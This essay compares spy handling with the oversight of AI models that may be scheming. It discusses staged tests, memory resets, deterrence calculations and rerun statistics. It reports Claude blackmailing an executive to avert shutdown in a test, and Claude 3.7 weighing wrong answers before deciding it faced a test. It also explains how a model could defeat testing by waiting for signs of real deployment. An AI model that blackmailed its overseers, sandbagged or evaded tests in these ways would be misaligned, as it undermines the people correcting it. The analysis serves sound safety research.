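# Where the comparison between handling spies and overseeing AI models breaks down

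## Why compare an AI model with a spy, and what does spy handling assume?

Intelligence services depend on people whose loyalty they cannot verify. A *human agent* is a person who works secretly for an intelligence service. He is useful because he can reach things the service cannot, but the same access lets him do harm if he really works for someone else. His *handler* is the intelligence officer who directs him and judges how far to trust him. The handler has to make that judgment on incomplete evidence and keep making it for as long as the case runs.

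Organisations that use advanced AI models are moving into a similar position. In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director said that within a couple of years the agency would have AI co-workers in its analytic platforms, helping to draft key judgements (Graves, 2026, *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*). A model needs access to sensitive material to be useful in such a role. Its *overseers*, the people or organisation responsible for what it does, may see only good behaviour and still not know whether the model would behave well if it had a real opportunity not to. Some researchers have therefore turned to spy handling and counterintelligence for help. How much these fields can help depends on how closely a model resembles the people that intelligence services designed their methods for.

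### What a model is, and what it might hide

A present-day language model consists of *weights*, stored numbers that are fixed by training and identical in every exact copy. To run the model, a computer loads the weights and feeds in text. The text and data the running model processes are its *context*, which serves as its working memory. The computer combines the context with the weights in many steps, and the intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. The last step produces a prediction of the next fragment of text. The computer then adds a fragment to the context and repeats the process.

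An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own task and context. A company can run thousands of instances from the same weights. Ordinary use leaves the weights unchanged, so an instance has no memory beyond its context and any stored notes it can read. Overseers can *reset* a model, returning it to an earlier saved state with no memory of what followed. They can also *rerun* it from the same starting point, with the input unchanged or altered in one respect.

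People compare AI models with spies because a model might be *scheming*, which means behaving well to win trust while pursuing a goal its overseers would reject. A model that gives a wrong answer out of ignorance or misreads an instruction is not scheming. *AI control* is research on keeping the use of models safe even if they are scheming. Researchers in this field accept from the start that the attempt to make the model trustworthy may have failed.

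A broader term, *insider*, covers someone or something with authorised access that it can misuse. The best-known laboratory case involves an insider. In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Claude control of a fictional firm's email account. Claude could read in the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon, and it threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Graves reports that Anthropic then tried similar set-ups on 16 models from several developers, and that most showed some propensity to blackmail. The researchers had engineered the situation, and by May 2026 Anthropic was reporting a blackmail rate near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude also made its threat openly, without first gaining anyone's trust. The experiment is therefore evidence that a model can misuse legitimate access under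 pressure, but not that it was scheming.

### Two jobs inside counterintelligence

In *What Are We Talking About Now, When We Talk About Counterintelligence?*, Ehrman (2024) defines counterintelligence as studying foreign intelligence services and applying what one learns. He includes both vetting human agents and hunting for spies at home in the term. Comparisons with AI tend to treat these two jobs as one, although the officers who do them start with different knowledge.

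An officer who runs a human agent knows whom to suspect. He fears that the agent is a *double agent*, who pretends to serve one service while another controls him. Begoum's *Observations on the Double Agent*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in the early 1960s, describes a double agent as someone who has a working relationship with both sides and withholds significant information from one on the other's instructions. A service can get some use even out of an agent it knows to be disloyal. Begoum explains that it may continue running an agent whom the adversary has turned back against it, either to keep him alive if the adversary holds him or to learn what sort of deceptive material the adversary hands out and who approves it.

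Misjudging such a person can do serious damage, however. Ehrman, a veteran of CIA counterintelligence, now holds that a well-run double-agent operation can devastate the service it targets. In 2009 he wrote that running double agents was seldom worth the effort, but he withdrew that claim as totally wrong after studying double-agent cases, including many in which the CIA was the victim.

When a service hunts for a traitor on its own staff, it starts without a suspect, and there may be no traitor at all. Begoum calls such traitors penetrations and distinguishes them from double agents, since they normally hold a staff or officer post in the service they betray. Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Aldrich Ames of the CIA, who both spied for Moscow, are well-known American examples. Such a traitor already has wide access because his job requires it, and the service cannot cut off that access for everyone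 and still function.

An AI model working inside an organisation resembles both a staff member and a doubtful agent. It has a staff member's kind of access, but its overseers know from the first day that it is the one to doubt, as a handler does with a stranger who walks in and offers his services, and they use it anyway. This matters when someone borrows a method, because spy-hunters look for a rare traitor in a mostly loyal workforce, whereas a handler who doubts an agent does so throughout and limits what the agent learns.

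### The working methods

A service vets a candidate before trusting him. Begoum expects one or two interviews to provide enough information for a polygraph test, a search of the files and an investigation of any leads the candidate has offered. He urges speed, because "it is not possible to un-recruit a man". The most dangerous things a candidate can hide are earlier ties to an intelligence service and a second, secret channel to his real masters. Vetting continues after recruitment. The first of Begoum's twenty rules is that testing never stops, and he wants later polygraphs as well as early ones.

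A handler who checks a human agent's reports against other sources does not have to rely on the agent's word. Begoum thinks a service can accept cases it would otherwise reject outright if a separate operation gives it an independent view of the agent.

In a sting, investigators offer a suspect what looks like a chance to betray and watch what he does. The equivalent for an AI model is a *staged test*, a situation arranged to look like a real chance to misbehave. In a similar method used in double-agent work, a service passes chosen material to the adversary through the double and uses another operation to observe the reaction.

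Compartmentation means that each person learns only what his task requires. Handlers apply this strictly to double agents, working with the information the agent himself supplies and revealing nothing about the service's other sources or how much the service knows.

Begoum says the human agent should report everything the other side gives him, including money, gifts and equipment, and hand it over where security permits, because a man who keeps some of it "may grow confused about which side he is working for". Watching his meetings and monitoring his mail and telephone calls shows whether he is reporting honestly.

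All this gives a handler influence over a spy, and Begoum warns against mistaking it for anything stronger. He defines control as the capacity to start, change or stop someone's behaviour through physical or psychological leverage, and adds that "the areas of gray predominate". The adversary has leverage too, and a handler who presses a spy too bluntly, without understanding him, may drive him to confess everything to the other side.

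Nobody can say how often the methods succeed against spies, and that uncertainty remains when they are applied to AI. Begoum offers rules drawn from experience but no success rates. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) concede that much of personnel security, the discipline of managing risk from one's own staff, has only a limited basis in empirical evidence. Paul Martin once headed the British government body responsible for protective security, so the admission carries some weight. Stings have caught spies, according to Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?*, but it is hard to compare those successes with the number of spies who were never caught.

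### How far the comparison goes

Spies and AI models are most alike in the harm they can do as insiders. A model with access to classified files can leak them, just as an employee can. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum of policy recommendations for the US government, calls the insider risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. It applies a two-part test, in which an insider has authorised access to something of value and takes an action that can damage national security, intentionally or not. Models meet the first condition because the US military now runs them on classified networks. For the second, Apollo Research cites experiments in which models blackmailed people or sabotaged work, but acknowledges that behaviour in a contrived adversarial setting need not carry over to deployment.

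That test supports a narrower conclusion than the wording suggests. Two insiders can threaten the same harm and still call for different precautions, and the test doesn't address how to detect either of them. It also covers careless mistakes, so a model can meet it without scheming. Apollo Research therefore goes well beyond its own argument when it concludes that the models themselves have become functionally indistinguishable from human personnel. Its criticism of the rules is stronger. Most American insider-risk policies refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not cover a model that leaks or sabotages. Apollo proposes adversarial testing in the setting where the model will work, continuous monitoring, and control measures for models that get past both.

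Martin and Mercer want a common vocabulary for human and AI insiders. They define a human insider as a person whom an organisation has trusted with access and who breaks that trust through conduct that could do harm, and they say the definition works equally well with "entity" in place of "person". Human and AI insiders then differ by degree on the same five scales: how deliberate the harm is, how far an outside party directs it, how well the insider conceals it, whether the inclination arose before or after joining, and how much access the insider has. They add vulnerability to manipulation, the ability to act physically, and accountability.

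Martin and Mercer's taxonomy sorts cases well enough and can describe a disloyal clerk and a misbehaving model in the same terms, but that does not mean the same methods will catch both. Employers check a human applicant's identity documents, criminal record, work history and debts, and Martin and Mercer accept that none of these checks maps directly onto a model. The nearest substitutes they can find are the developer's published description of the model, its test results, and the quality of its training data.

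The vocabulary of betrayal is also open to the objection that it credits a model with intentions. Martin and Mercer take this objection seriously. They think that what looks like calculated deceit may be a by-product of statistical prediction from an ambiguous prompt. Graves, writing a year later, cites laboratory cases of concealment that fit this explanation less well, but her argument does not depend on motive. She grants that models do not betray for money or ideology, but says they come to hold an "insider-like position" once an organisation gives them tasks, access and discretion. She reserves counterintelligence for cases where a trusted system can shape what an institution believes while its own workings remain hard to inspect, and excludes ordinary errors, poor benchmark scores and software break-ins.

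For that case, Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, proposes a new kind of officer. The officer would work inside the agency, review which data each model accessed and which reports it helped shape, and re-examine the models periodically, as agencies reinvestigate cleared staff. If a model proved unreliable, the agency would have to work out which past judgements to reopen. But she says the analogy "bends in a useful way", because an institution cannot look inside an officer's mind but can probe a model's weights, copy the model, pause it and test it at scale.

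Redwood Research, a group that works on AI control, makes the most detailed comparison. Its "spies" are employees of an AI company who conspire to steal or misuse the company's models, so it compares AI models with traitors on the staff rather than with human agents who may not be trustworthy. Its "schemers" are models that might, for instance, try to steal their own weights or pass their goals on to a successor. It assumes that the threat is present in each case, asks how hard it would be to prevent the damage, and lists seven differences, roughly in order of importance.

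| Difference, most important first | Which threat it makes harder to stop |
|---|---|
| Schemers might all be colluding, while spies are few among the staff | Schemers |
| Employees have unmonitored time in which to plan and get outside help | Spies |
| Stings are probably easier to run on a model, because overseers can erase its memory | Spies |
| Catching one schemer may help enormously, while catching one spy may leave others unnoticed | Spies |
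| Models will probably take many more actions, among which a few harmful ones can go unseen | Schemers |
| Spies can act in the physical world | Spies |
| Schemers might have superhuman abilities of which nobody knows | Schemers |

Four of the seven differences make spies the harder opponent. Redwood Research still considers scheming AI models the more concerning threat, assuming each appears, so it must give considerable weight to the possibility of collusion, which is first on the list. Unknown superhuman ability is last, but that ranking looks more disputable as models improve.

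Redwood Research thinks spies are a likelier threat than scheming AI models, at least in the period before AI makes human work obsolete. Its post assigns 80 per cent to the argument that foreign governments will try to steal the technology and 25 per cent to the argument that models will turn out to be deceptively aligned, or scheming. Both figures are guesses, and the post prints each with a question mark. If we read them as the chances that the two threats appear, schemers are the greater expected danger only if they would do more than 3.2 times as much harm as spies (80 divided by 25), and the post does not estimate that ratio.

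Many defences against spies also apply to scheming models, but they will not be enough. Reducing one risk may also increase the other. A company that handed most of its work to models it did not trust might get rid of its spy problem but create a huge scheming problem.

### What the methods take for granted about people

Handlers developed their methods on human beings, and the methods depend on facts about people that an officer would hardly think to write down. One is that a person has a single continuous life and memory. Vetting therefore examines his past. For Begoum, the best clue to what a double agent will do is his original allegiance, including how long it lasted and whether he formed it freely. This continuity also limits the handler, because the agent remembers each test and can't go back to being who he was before recruitment. A person also has only one body, so he can attend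 only one meeting at a time, a surveillance team can follow him, and a service that can watch his home or workplace has some physical hold on him.

A handler can't see into a spy's mind, so he listens to the reasons the spy gives, watches what he does and infers the rest. Graves points out that interviews, financial checks and polygraphs all work from the outside. But the handler can assume that the spy has roughly human ability. According to Begoum, better training and experience usually give the case officer a decided edge, though it shrinks or even reverses when the double agent has been in the business longer. Even then, the double agent is a person, and defenders have a decent idea of what a person can do.

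Each person has his own motives, which he brings from a life outside the service. Begoum mentions money, religion, politics and revenge, and in some cases a masochistic desire for punishment by both sides. A handler who understands a person's motive knows what to offer him or threaten him with. Because motives are individual, one person's treachery is little reason to suspect his colleagues.

Finally, the methods assume that most colleagues are loyal. Organisations rely on staff to report co-workers who behave oddly and to review one another's work, but neither safeguard works if the colleague shares the spy's aims. Redwood Research thinks it very unlikely that even 10 per cent of an AI company's employees are spies, so a reviewer chosen at random would probably be loyal.

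## What does an overseer gain by erasing a model's memory and testing it again?

Investigators run stings on drug dealers and suspected spies, but hardly ever on ordinary employees. Steve Kelly, a retired FBI special agent, explained why in *[Fireside Chat] Control & Computer Security*, a recorded conversation with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Stings take a lot of resources, because undercover officers have to get involved with the target and sometimes trade with him. They also risk entrapment, which means inducing someone to do what he was not otherwise inclined to do. For that reason, Kelly said, investigators first need *predication*, or enough grounds for suspicion to open a full investigation. Choosing an employee at random and trying to get him to hand over classified information would be "highly unusual". Shlegeris added that FBI insiders who sell secrets usually try hard to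 hide their identities and don't simply agree to sell to a Russian they meet in a bar, so even making a plausible approach takes a lot of work.

Some organisations do test everyone. American airport security tries to get forbidden items past its own screeners, and many employers send staff fake phishing emails. Kelly admitted he had fallen for one, and said he had never heard of anyone losing a job over it. These tests are cheap, but they measure alertness and reveal little about loyalty.

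Another drawback of stings on people is that they can arouse suspicion. Kelly touched on this only in a joke, saying that if attractive women suddenly started approaching him, he would wonder why. A spy who sees through a sting learns that the service suspects him and what its stings look like. He can then lie low or warn his handlers. Even a man who turns the offer down without suspecting anything will remember it, and a second offer will seem stranger. A service therefore gets about one good attempt per suspect and has reason to save it until the evidence is already strong.

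### What a reset changes

Overseers can repeat a test on a model without the first attempt making it suspicious during the second. They start an instance from a saved state, give it a staged opportunity to misbehave and record what it does. Then they discard the instance, restore any files it changed and start a new one from the same state.

After erasing a model's memory, overseers can repeat a fake offer that the model saw through, with the suspicious detail changed. Redwood Research expects them to run many variants of each sting and to control what the model knows about its situation, which they could never do with an employee who reads the news and has friends. It also says that stings on people have an advantage, because a spy has to communicate with his handlers and investigators may be able to provoke him into doing something blatant, whereas a model's misconduct may be harder to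 tell from a mistake.

Overseers can also justify putting more effort into testing a model than handlers can into testing a spy. Because a model's instances share their weights, overseers who test one learn something about all of them, and they can spread the effort over all the work the model will ever do. Shlegeris compared the model to an employee who lives for a million years, on whom an employer could reasonably spend 1,000 person-years of sting operations, or 0.1 per cent of the employee's working life.

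Kelly pointed out that a model has no constitutional rights, so overseers don't need grounds for suspicion before they test it. Entrapment is still a problem, because it also affects what a test proves. A scenario that puts enough pressure on the model may produce misconduct that would never occur in ordinary work, and repeating the scenario many times will not correct the error.

The idea of testing copies for loyalty is older than today's language models. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) applied it to emulations, hypothetical programs that reproduce the workings of a particular human brain. All copies of one saved emulation would begin with the same loyalties, so an organisation could examine some of them through psychological tests, "staged situations" and direct inspection of the software, and then employ others with confidence. But the copies'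 values might change as they had different experiences. Shulman therefore proposed using emulations that agreed to be deleted after a limited time, before their values could drift, and replacing each with a fresh copy of the tested state.

Shulman also saw a use for resets in protecting secrets. Two countries that distrust each other could admit joint teams of inspectors and regularly return the inspectors to a saved state, so that neither country would have to fear what they had learned.

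Present-day models suit this scheme better than emulations would in one way, because their weights stay fixed in use and a reset removes any drift. But Shulman's emulations accept deletion out of devotion to a common cause, and a scheming model has no such devotion to its overseers. The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Copies that adapt to different jobs become good at them, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind, so an organisation that keeps going back to a single trusted copy gives up much of that improvement.

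### How many staged tests would deter a model?

Stings catch people, and they also deter people who expect them. A short calculation shows how much testing deterrence would take. Suppose that overseers mix one real opportunity to do harm, at random, with *k* staged tests that look exactly like it. If the model acts on the real opportunity it gains *G*, and if it acts on a staged one it loses *L*. It cannot tell the *k* + 1 situations apart, so the chance that any one of them is real is 1/(*k* + 1). On average, acting brings it

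(*G* − *kL*) / (*k* + 1),

which is positive only if *G* is greater than *k* times *L*. If success is worth 50 times as much to the model as getting caught would cost it, more than 50 tests for each real opportunity make acting a losing bet.

If the model notices something that is 20 times as likely to appear in a real opportunity as in a test, the odds that the opportunity is real rise from 1:*k* to 20:*k*. Overseers then need more than 20 × 50 = 1,000 tests. In general, the number of tests must exceed the ratio of gain to loss multiplied by the strength of the evidence.

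| Gain from success, relative to the loss if caught | Tests needed if they look identical to real opportunities | If the evidence favours "real" by 20 | If the evidence favours "real" by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | more than 10 | more than 200 | more than 1,000 |
| 50 | more than 50 | more than 1,000 | more than 5,000 |
| 200 | more than 200 | more than 4,000 | more than 20,000 |

Making the tests twice as hard to recognise saves as much work as halving their number. Whether overseers can manage the remaining tests depends on how often real opportunities occur. If one occurs in every 100,000 tasks, running 1,000 tests per opportunity adds one per cent to the workload. If one occurs in every 100 tasks, overseers would have to run ten tests for each real task, and removing the opportunities would take less work.

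The calculation assumes that the model behaves as if it weighs gains against losses. A model that misbehaves on impulse, or that follows a rule whatever the consequences, won't respond to the odds. The model also has to expect the tests, because tests it doesn't know about can't deter it, though they may catch it. Overseers must notice when it misbehaves, and it must have something to lose. An instance that cares only about its own task and faces erasure anyway may have nothing to lose, and if *L* is zero, no number of tests is enough. By contrast, a service can run very few stings on human spies, but they face prison or worse, so even a small chance that an offer is a trap may deter them.

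### Players who cannot remember

Resets matter because a model that remembered its tests could count them. Game theorists say that a player who forgets what he did or knew earlier has *imperfect recall*. The best-known example is the absent-minded driver, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. To get home, the driver must leave a highway at the second exit. The first exit leads somewhere dangerous, and if he misses both he spends the night at a motel. The exits look the same, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one. Getting home is worth 4 to him, the motel 1 and the dangerous place 0. If he plans to exit, he will always leave at the first exit and get 0, so he sets out intending to drive past both exits and get 1. But when he reaches an exit, it seems as likely to be the second as the first, so turning off seems worth 2 on average and he is tempted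 to change his plan. His best plan is to turn off with probability 1/3 at each exit, which is worth 4/3 on average.

A model that overseers reset between tests cannot tell whether it is in a test or doing real work, so whatever disposition it has will govern its conduct in both. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) study an overseer who must decide whether to deploy an AI that may be misaligned, meaning that it prefers an action she would reject. She can't punish it or restrict its choices. If a misaligned AI knows when it is being tested, it behaves well until she deploys it, and the tests are useless. If it doesn't know, any test might be its real chance to take the action it prefers. Some misaligned AIs will take that action during a test and reveal themselves, and those that don't must hold back in real work too.

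The second effect can make even a misaligned AI worth using. Suppose the AI gains 3 whenever it misbehaves in deployment and loses 1 whenever it behaves well. It would still prefer to be deployed if it had to behave well less than three-quarters of the time. An overseer who gains 2 from good behavior and loses 1 from bad benefits if the AI behaves well more than a third of the time. Both therefore gain from deployment if the AI behaves well between a third and three-quarters of the time, much as an intelligence service may keep running a double agent it has identified. If the overseer runs enough tests and commits in advance to a rule for when to deploy, it can push the AI almost to the point where the AI no longer gains from deployment.

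Chen and colleagues also consider a player with a normal memory. An overseer could keep such a player unsure whether a task is real by varying the number of tests at random. This works if she can commit to it in advance, but she must sometimes hand over the real task without any test, to someone who may then be certain to betray her. If nothing binds her to do that, the tests become useless. In their model, memory erasure makes testing worthwhile for an overseer who cannot make this commitment. A handler cannot erase a spy's memory, so for tests to be useful, the handler would sometimes have to assign the real task without testing the spy first, and be known to do so.

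A clean test record is weaker evidence of alignment when a model can choose how often to misbehave. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and then uses it for 10,000 jobs, provided it never writes insecure code in testing. The company initially puts the chance that the assistant is misaligned at 50 per cent. If a misaligned assistant always sabotaged one job in a hundred, its chance of passing the tests would be less than 1 in 20,000. But an assistant that chooses its own rate, and cannot tell tests from real jobs, can expect to commit the most sabotage at a rate of about one job in a thousand. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing, after which it sabotages about ten real jobs. So after 1,000 clean tests the company should still put the chance of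 misalignment at about 27 per cent (0.37 divided by 1.37), though testing has cut the sabotage from a possible 10,000 jobs to about ten.

That example assumes that the assistant values honest work no more than not being used, so it loses nothing by being caught and no amount of testing deters it completely. But under the paper's formula, if an honest job is worth more to the assistant than 1/1,001 of a sabotaged one, its best rate of sabotage falls to zero. This is the same rule as in the deterrence calculation, with the value of honest work in place of the loss.

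Repeated testing stops helping if some real jobs contain a sign that could never appear in a test. The AI can then behave well whenever it is in doubt and wait for the sign. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues show that extra tests may reveal nothing in such a case. In the deterrence calculation, no finite number of tests is enough when the sign is conclusive. Chen and colleagues find that, with enough tests, an overseer who has committed to a scheme can still screen out misaligned AIs that receive partial information. The two findings are compatible if that information always leaves the AI in some doubt.

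A reset also lets overseers run the model on a task to see what it will do before they let it act. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, analyse games in which one player can pay to simulate another. In their example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI invest it. Honest management would earn $25,000 for each side, but the company may have instructed the AI to steal everything. Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI first. The AI doesn't know whether she has done so, or can't react if it does. Without simulation, the company would probably cheat, so Alice doesn't invest. When she can simulate, there is a stable outcome in which she does so five times out of six and otherwise trusts the AI without checking, while the company cheats 7 per cent of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company $25,000.

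When simulation gets cheaper, the company cheats less, even though Alice does not check more often. At a price of $1,000, it would cheat only 1 per cent of the time. This benefit is not guaranteed, because mutual distrust is also a stable outcome of the same game, with the company likely to cheat and Alice refusing to deal. In other games, simulation leaves both sides worse off because they could cooperate only if the simulated player kept something private.

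### What a reset leaves behind

A reset restores only what the overseers saved. Before the reset, an instance may have written files, sent emails, added to a memory store that later instances read, or left messages for other instances. Overseers can restore everything together in a sealed test environment, but in a live system some of this has already left the system. A later instance that finds an odd log entry also has a clue to what happened before the reset, much as a spy who lost his memory could learn from a diary he had kept.

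Products with lasting memory make this harder. An assistant that carries notes about a user or project between sessions is useful because of those notes, so nobody wants to wipe them after every test. Overseers can run tests on a copy of the notes instead, but then the staged opportunity has to fit months of real history, and any detail that doesn't fit is evidence of staging. If a future system kept changing its own weights as it worked, the saved state would gradually stop matching the system in use, and old test results would become less informative about it. Hanson's objection applies here too, since restoring an early state would discard what the system had learned on the job.

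Some designers want an AI to forget for other reasons. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of a medical AI that selects blood donors and deletes what it knows about the patients it finds unsuitable. The paper also repeats the point that testing in simulation depends on the AI being unable to tell the simulation from the real world.

Resetting a model does not remove anything it learned in training from published accounts of tests. Developers train models on much of the internet, and Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues warn that a model might therefore recognise any benchmark, either because it has seen it or by inference from other material. People also write more about useful tests. Anthropic's blackmail scenario is now one of the most widely discussed tests of a model, so when a later Claude behaves well in it, this may be because training improved its conduct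 or because it recognises the scenario. Models do sometimes recognise tests. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues reproduce reasoning in which Claude 3.7 considers giving wrong answers, decides that it is probably facing a test of ethics and answers correctly. They also mention a precedent from computer security, where defenders set up decoy machines, virus writers design their programs to avoid them, and defenders build better decoys.

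A handler can use a sting on a person only once, but overseers can run the same staged test thousands of times on a single version of a model in a sealed environment. If the test becomes widely known, however, the next version may have learned about it in training. Overseers who want to reuse a test on later models therefore have to keep it secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to check their results.

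### Could the tests wrong the model?

Kelly's remark about constitutional rights settles the legal question for now, but not the moral one. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, a brain emulation whose makers test her much as overseers would test a model. They let her believe she has escaped into the real world and give her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory and adjust her. Bradley and Saad argue that if Emma has moral interests, the makers wrong her by deceiving her on a vast scale for purposes other than her good, and wrong her copies by destroying them.

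They extend the argument to the near-term successors of today's language models. They don't claim that these systems will certainly be conscious, and they cite a 2023 report that found no AI system at the time was. But they think that even if there were only a 1 per cent chance that Emma has interests comparable to a human's, her treatment would need justification because so many copies are involved. If the same probability applied to a model, and each instance counted separately, guarding one real opportunity with 1,000 staged tests would wrong ten individuals in expectation.

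The charge of destruction seems to me the weaker of the two, at least for short tests. Overseers who discard an instance delete a few minutes or hours of context but keep the weights and the starting state. Shulman noted that someone who cares about psychological similarity might regard deleting a recent copy as no worse than waking up with no memory of a night out. Bradley and Saad answer that personal identity is too elusive to rely on here, and that keeping backups only creates more beings who may later be destroyed. Their reply is stronger for an instance that has worked for months and built up its own history.

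Deception is harder to excuse. The makers could argue that a catastrophe would be worse. Bradley and Saad accept that this defence may work in principle, but they distrust it because people have so often used it to justify harming outsiders. The defence is also awkward coming from a company that chose to create the danger. The makers can't easily rely on consent either, because Emma cannot give informed consent to something they must hide from her.

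Overseers could reduce the deception by telling a model truthfully that many of its opportunities to misbehave will be staged, as employers tell staff to expect phishing tests. This is compatible with deterrence, which depends on the model expecting tests, and Chen and colleagues already assume that the AI knows the rules of the game but not its current position in it. Each scenario would still contain falsehoods, and a model, unlike an employee, cannot resign if it dislikes the arrangement. Better imitations of real work would also reduce the deception, because overseers could then deter the same misconduct with fewer tests.

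## What can many reruns of one model show that a human agent's record cannot?

Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, offered information to the CIA in Geneva in June 1962 and defected to the United States in early 1964. Some CIA officers believed that the KGB had sent him to deceive them. The agency held him in solitary confinement for more than three years, and afterwards its officers still disagreed about whether he was a genuine defector.

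John Hart reviewed the case for the CIA in 1976 and gave the agency's version under oath to the House Select Committee on Assassinations (HSCA) two years later. In the HSCA's *Testimony of John Hart*, he blames much of the suspicion of Nosenko on bad handling. Nosenko told Hart that he had been drunk at all the Geneva meetings. An officer with limited Russian took notes there, and the CIA based its supposed transcripts on those notes instead of the tapes. Another Soviet defector later compared the transcripts with the tapes and, as Hart remembered it, reported 150 discrepancies after a cursory check. In one case, Nosenko had mentioned attending a naval preparatory school, but the transcript had him graduating from a famous military academy, and his interrogators took the claim as evidence that he was lying.

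An earlier defector, whom Hart called Mr. X, had also warned that the KGB would send someone to discredit him. The CIA gave Mr. X the records of Nosenko's interviews and let him suggest questions. Hart told the HSCA that from then on the agency was trying to break Nosenko rather than find out what he knew. It confined him for 1,277 days and questioned him on only 292 of them. Before his first polygraph test, the operator had instructions to tell him afterward that he had failed.

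Even Nosenko's best information did not settle whether he was a real defector. He helped the Americans find 52 microphones in their Moscow embassy. Hart thought the Soviets would never have given those away to make a false defector believable, but Nosenko's accusers thought they might have.

Successive reviews reached different conclusions. According to a paper on the case published by The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, a CIA security officer found in 1967 that the question was still open and that only patient, friendly questioning could resolve it. The agency then cleared Nosenko, and a CIA record of a briefing in May 1978 describes both the CIA and the FBI as "firmly committed" to the view that he was genuine. MuckRock's *CIA abandoned logic to clear Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko* recounts that the House committee was nevertheless certain he had lied about Lee Harvey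 Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin, in 1964, in 1978 or both times. Bagley, the officer responsible for the case until 1967, also still disputed the agency's conclusion, and in *Prepared Testimony of Mr. Tennent H. Bagley* (1978) he told the committee that Hart had misled it. Both men had a stake in the dispute, since Hart spoke for the agency and Bagley had run the operation that Hart was criticising.

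Drink, poor memory, bad translation, fear and deceit could each explain a contradiction in Nosenko's story. To tell these causes apart, investigators would have had to go back to the same week of 1962, question him sober and with a fluent interviewer, and compare his answers. They could only question him again later, after he had changed. In October 1966 examiners kept him on the polygraph for more than 28 hours in total, sometimes leaving him strapped to the chair during their breaks. The sessions produced more readings, but two years of isolation had already affected him.

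### Changing one thing at a time

With a model, overseers can make the comparison that was impossible with Nosenko. In a *counterfactual rerun*, they run the model many times with one detail in the input, such as a sentence suggesting that nobody will read the logs, and many times without it. They keep the weights, the instructions and the files the same. If the model behaves worse when the sentence is present, the sentence is the cause, because nothing else differed.

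Many runs are necessary because a model can respond differently to the same input. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of text, and the computer normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. An unusual pick early on can change the rest of the answer. Even when the computer always picks the most likely fragment, tiny rounding differences between machines can occasionally change which fragment that is. A single run therefore shows only one of the model's possible behaviours, and reruns show how common each one is.

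Suppose the model commits 40 bad acts in 1,000 runs with the sentence and 5 in 1,000 without it. The rates are 4 per cent and 0.5 per cent, so the difference is 3.5 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how far chance alone is likely to move the result, is

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000 + 0.005 × 0.995 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0066,

or 0.66 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 per cent interval of about 2.2 to 4.8 points. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for a difference of that size. If overseers had run the model just once each way, they would have seen no bad act at all about 96 per cent of the time, and a handler never gets more than one run of a human agent.

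The interval accounts for chance variation but not for mistakes in the design. Adding a sentence about the logs also makes the input longer and draws attention to logs in general. Overseers can check for these side effects by running a third version with a harmless sentence of the same length, such as one stating that the logs are in English.

A thousand reruns of one scenario also reveal little about other scenarios. Runs of the same scenario tend to resemble one another. If overseers run 20 scenarios 50 times each, and the correlation between runs within a scenario is 0.2, the 1,000 runs carry only as much information about the general rate as about 93 independent runs (1,000 divided by 1 + 49 × 0.2). Writing more scenarios is usually better than repeating the same ones more often.

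### How much trust does a clean record earn?

Handlers and employers give more trust to people who have behaved well for a long time. Martin and Mercer would judge whether a person or an AI deserves trust by consistency, good intentions, integrity and competence. But they warn that users may trust a mostly accurate model too much and miss one very damaging lie.

Overseers can use a model's clean runs to calculate an upper limit on its rate of bad acts. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no bad acts in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean runs, overseers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. The model could still commit up to 1,000 bad acts in a million uses. Overseers would need about three million clean runs to bring the limit down to one bad act in a million uses.

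A human agent's record looks far weaker by this measure. If he has had ten real opportunities to betray the service and took none, the same calculation would allow a chance of betrayal as high as 26 per cent at the next one, even if the ten were independent. Handlers rely on such records anyway because they assume that character is fairly stable, and because the opportunities were real and the agent had a lot to lose or gain. A model's record can include thousands of times as many opportunities, but most of them may be artificial. The record also applies to only one set of weights. A man's record is still direct evidence about him after he learns a new skill, but when a developer trains a new version of a model, the old record is at best indirect evidence about the new version.

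Overseers can learn more from clean runs if they also measure how close the model came to misbehaving. A typical test has hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use answer billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by estimating the probability that each test query produces a bad response, either by running the query repeatedly or by reading the probability directly from the model's calculations. Many queries that seem safe have a small probability of producing one. The few riskiest queries account for much of the danger, so the method uses the ten riskiest in the test to predict how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to produce a bad response.

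The prediction relies on a regular pattern in how that worst probability grows. If we write the probability as 1 in 10 to some power, the power shrinks by roughly the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the table's invented case, the power falls from 6 to 4 within the test, so it shrinks by a third at each step.

| Number of queries | Chance of a bad response to the riskiest one | Basis |
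|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

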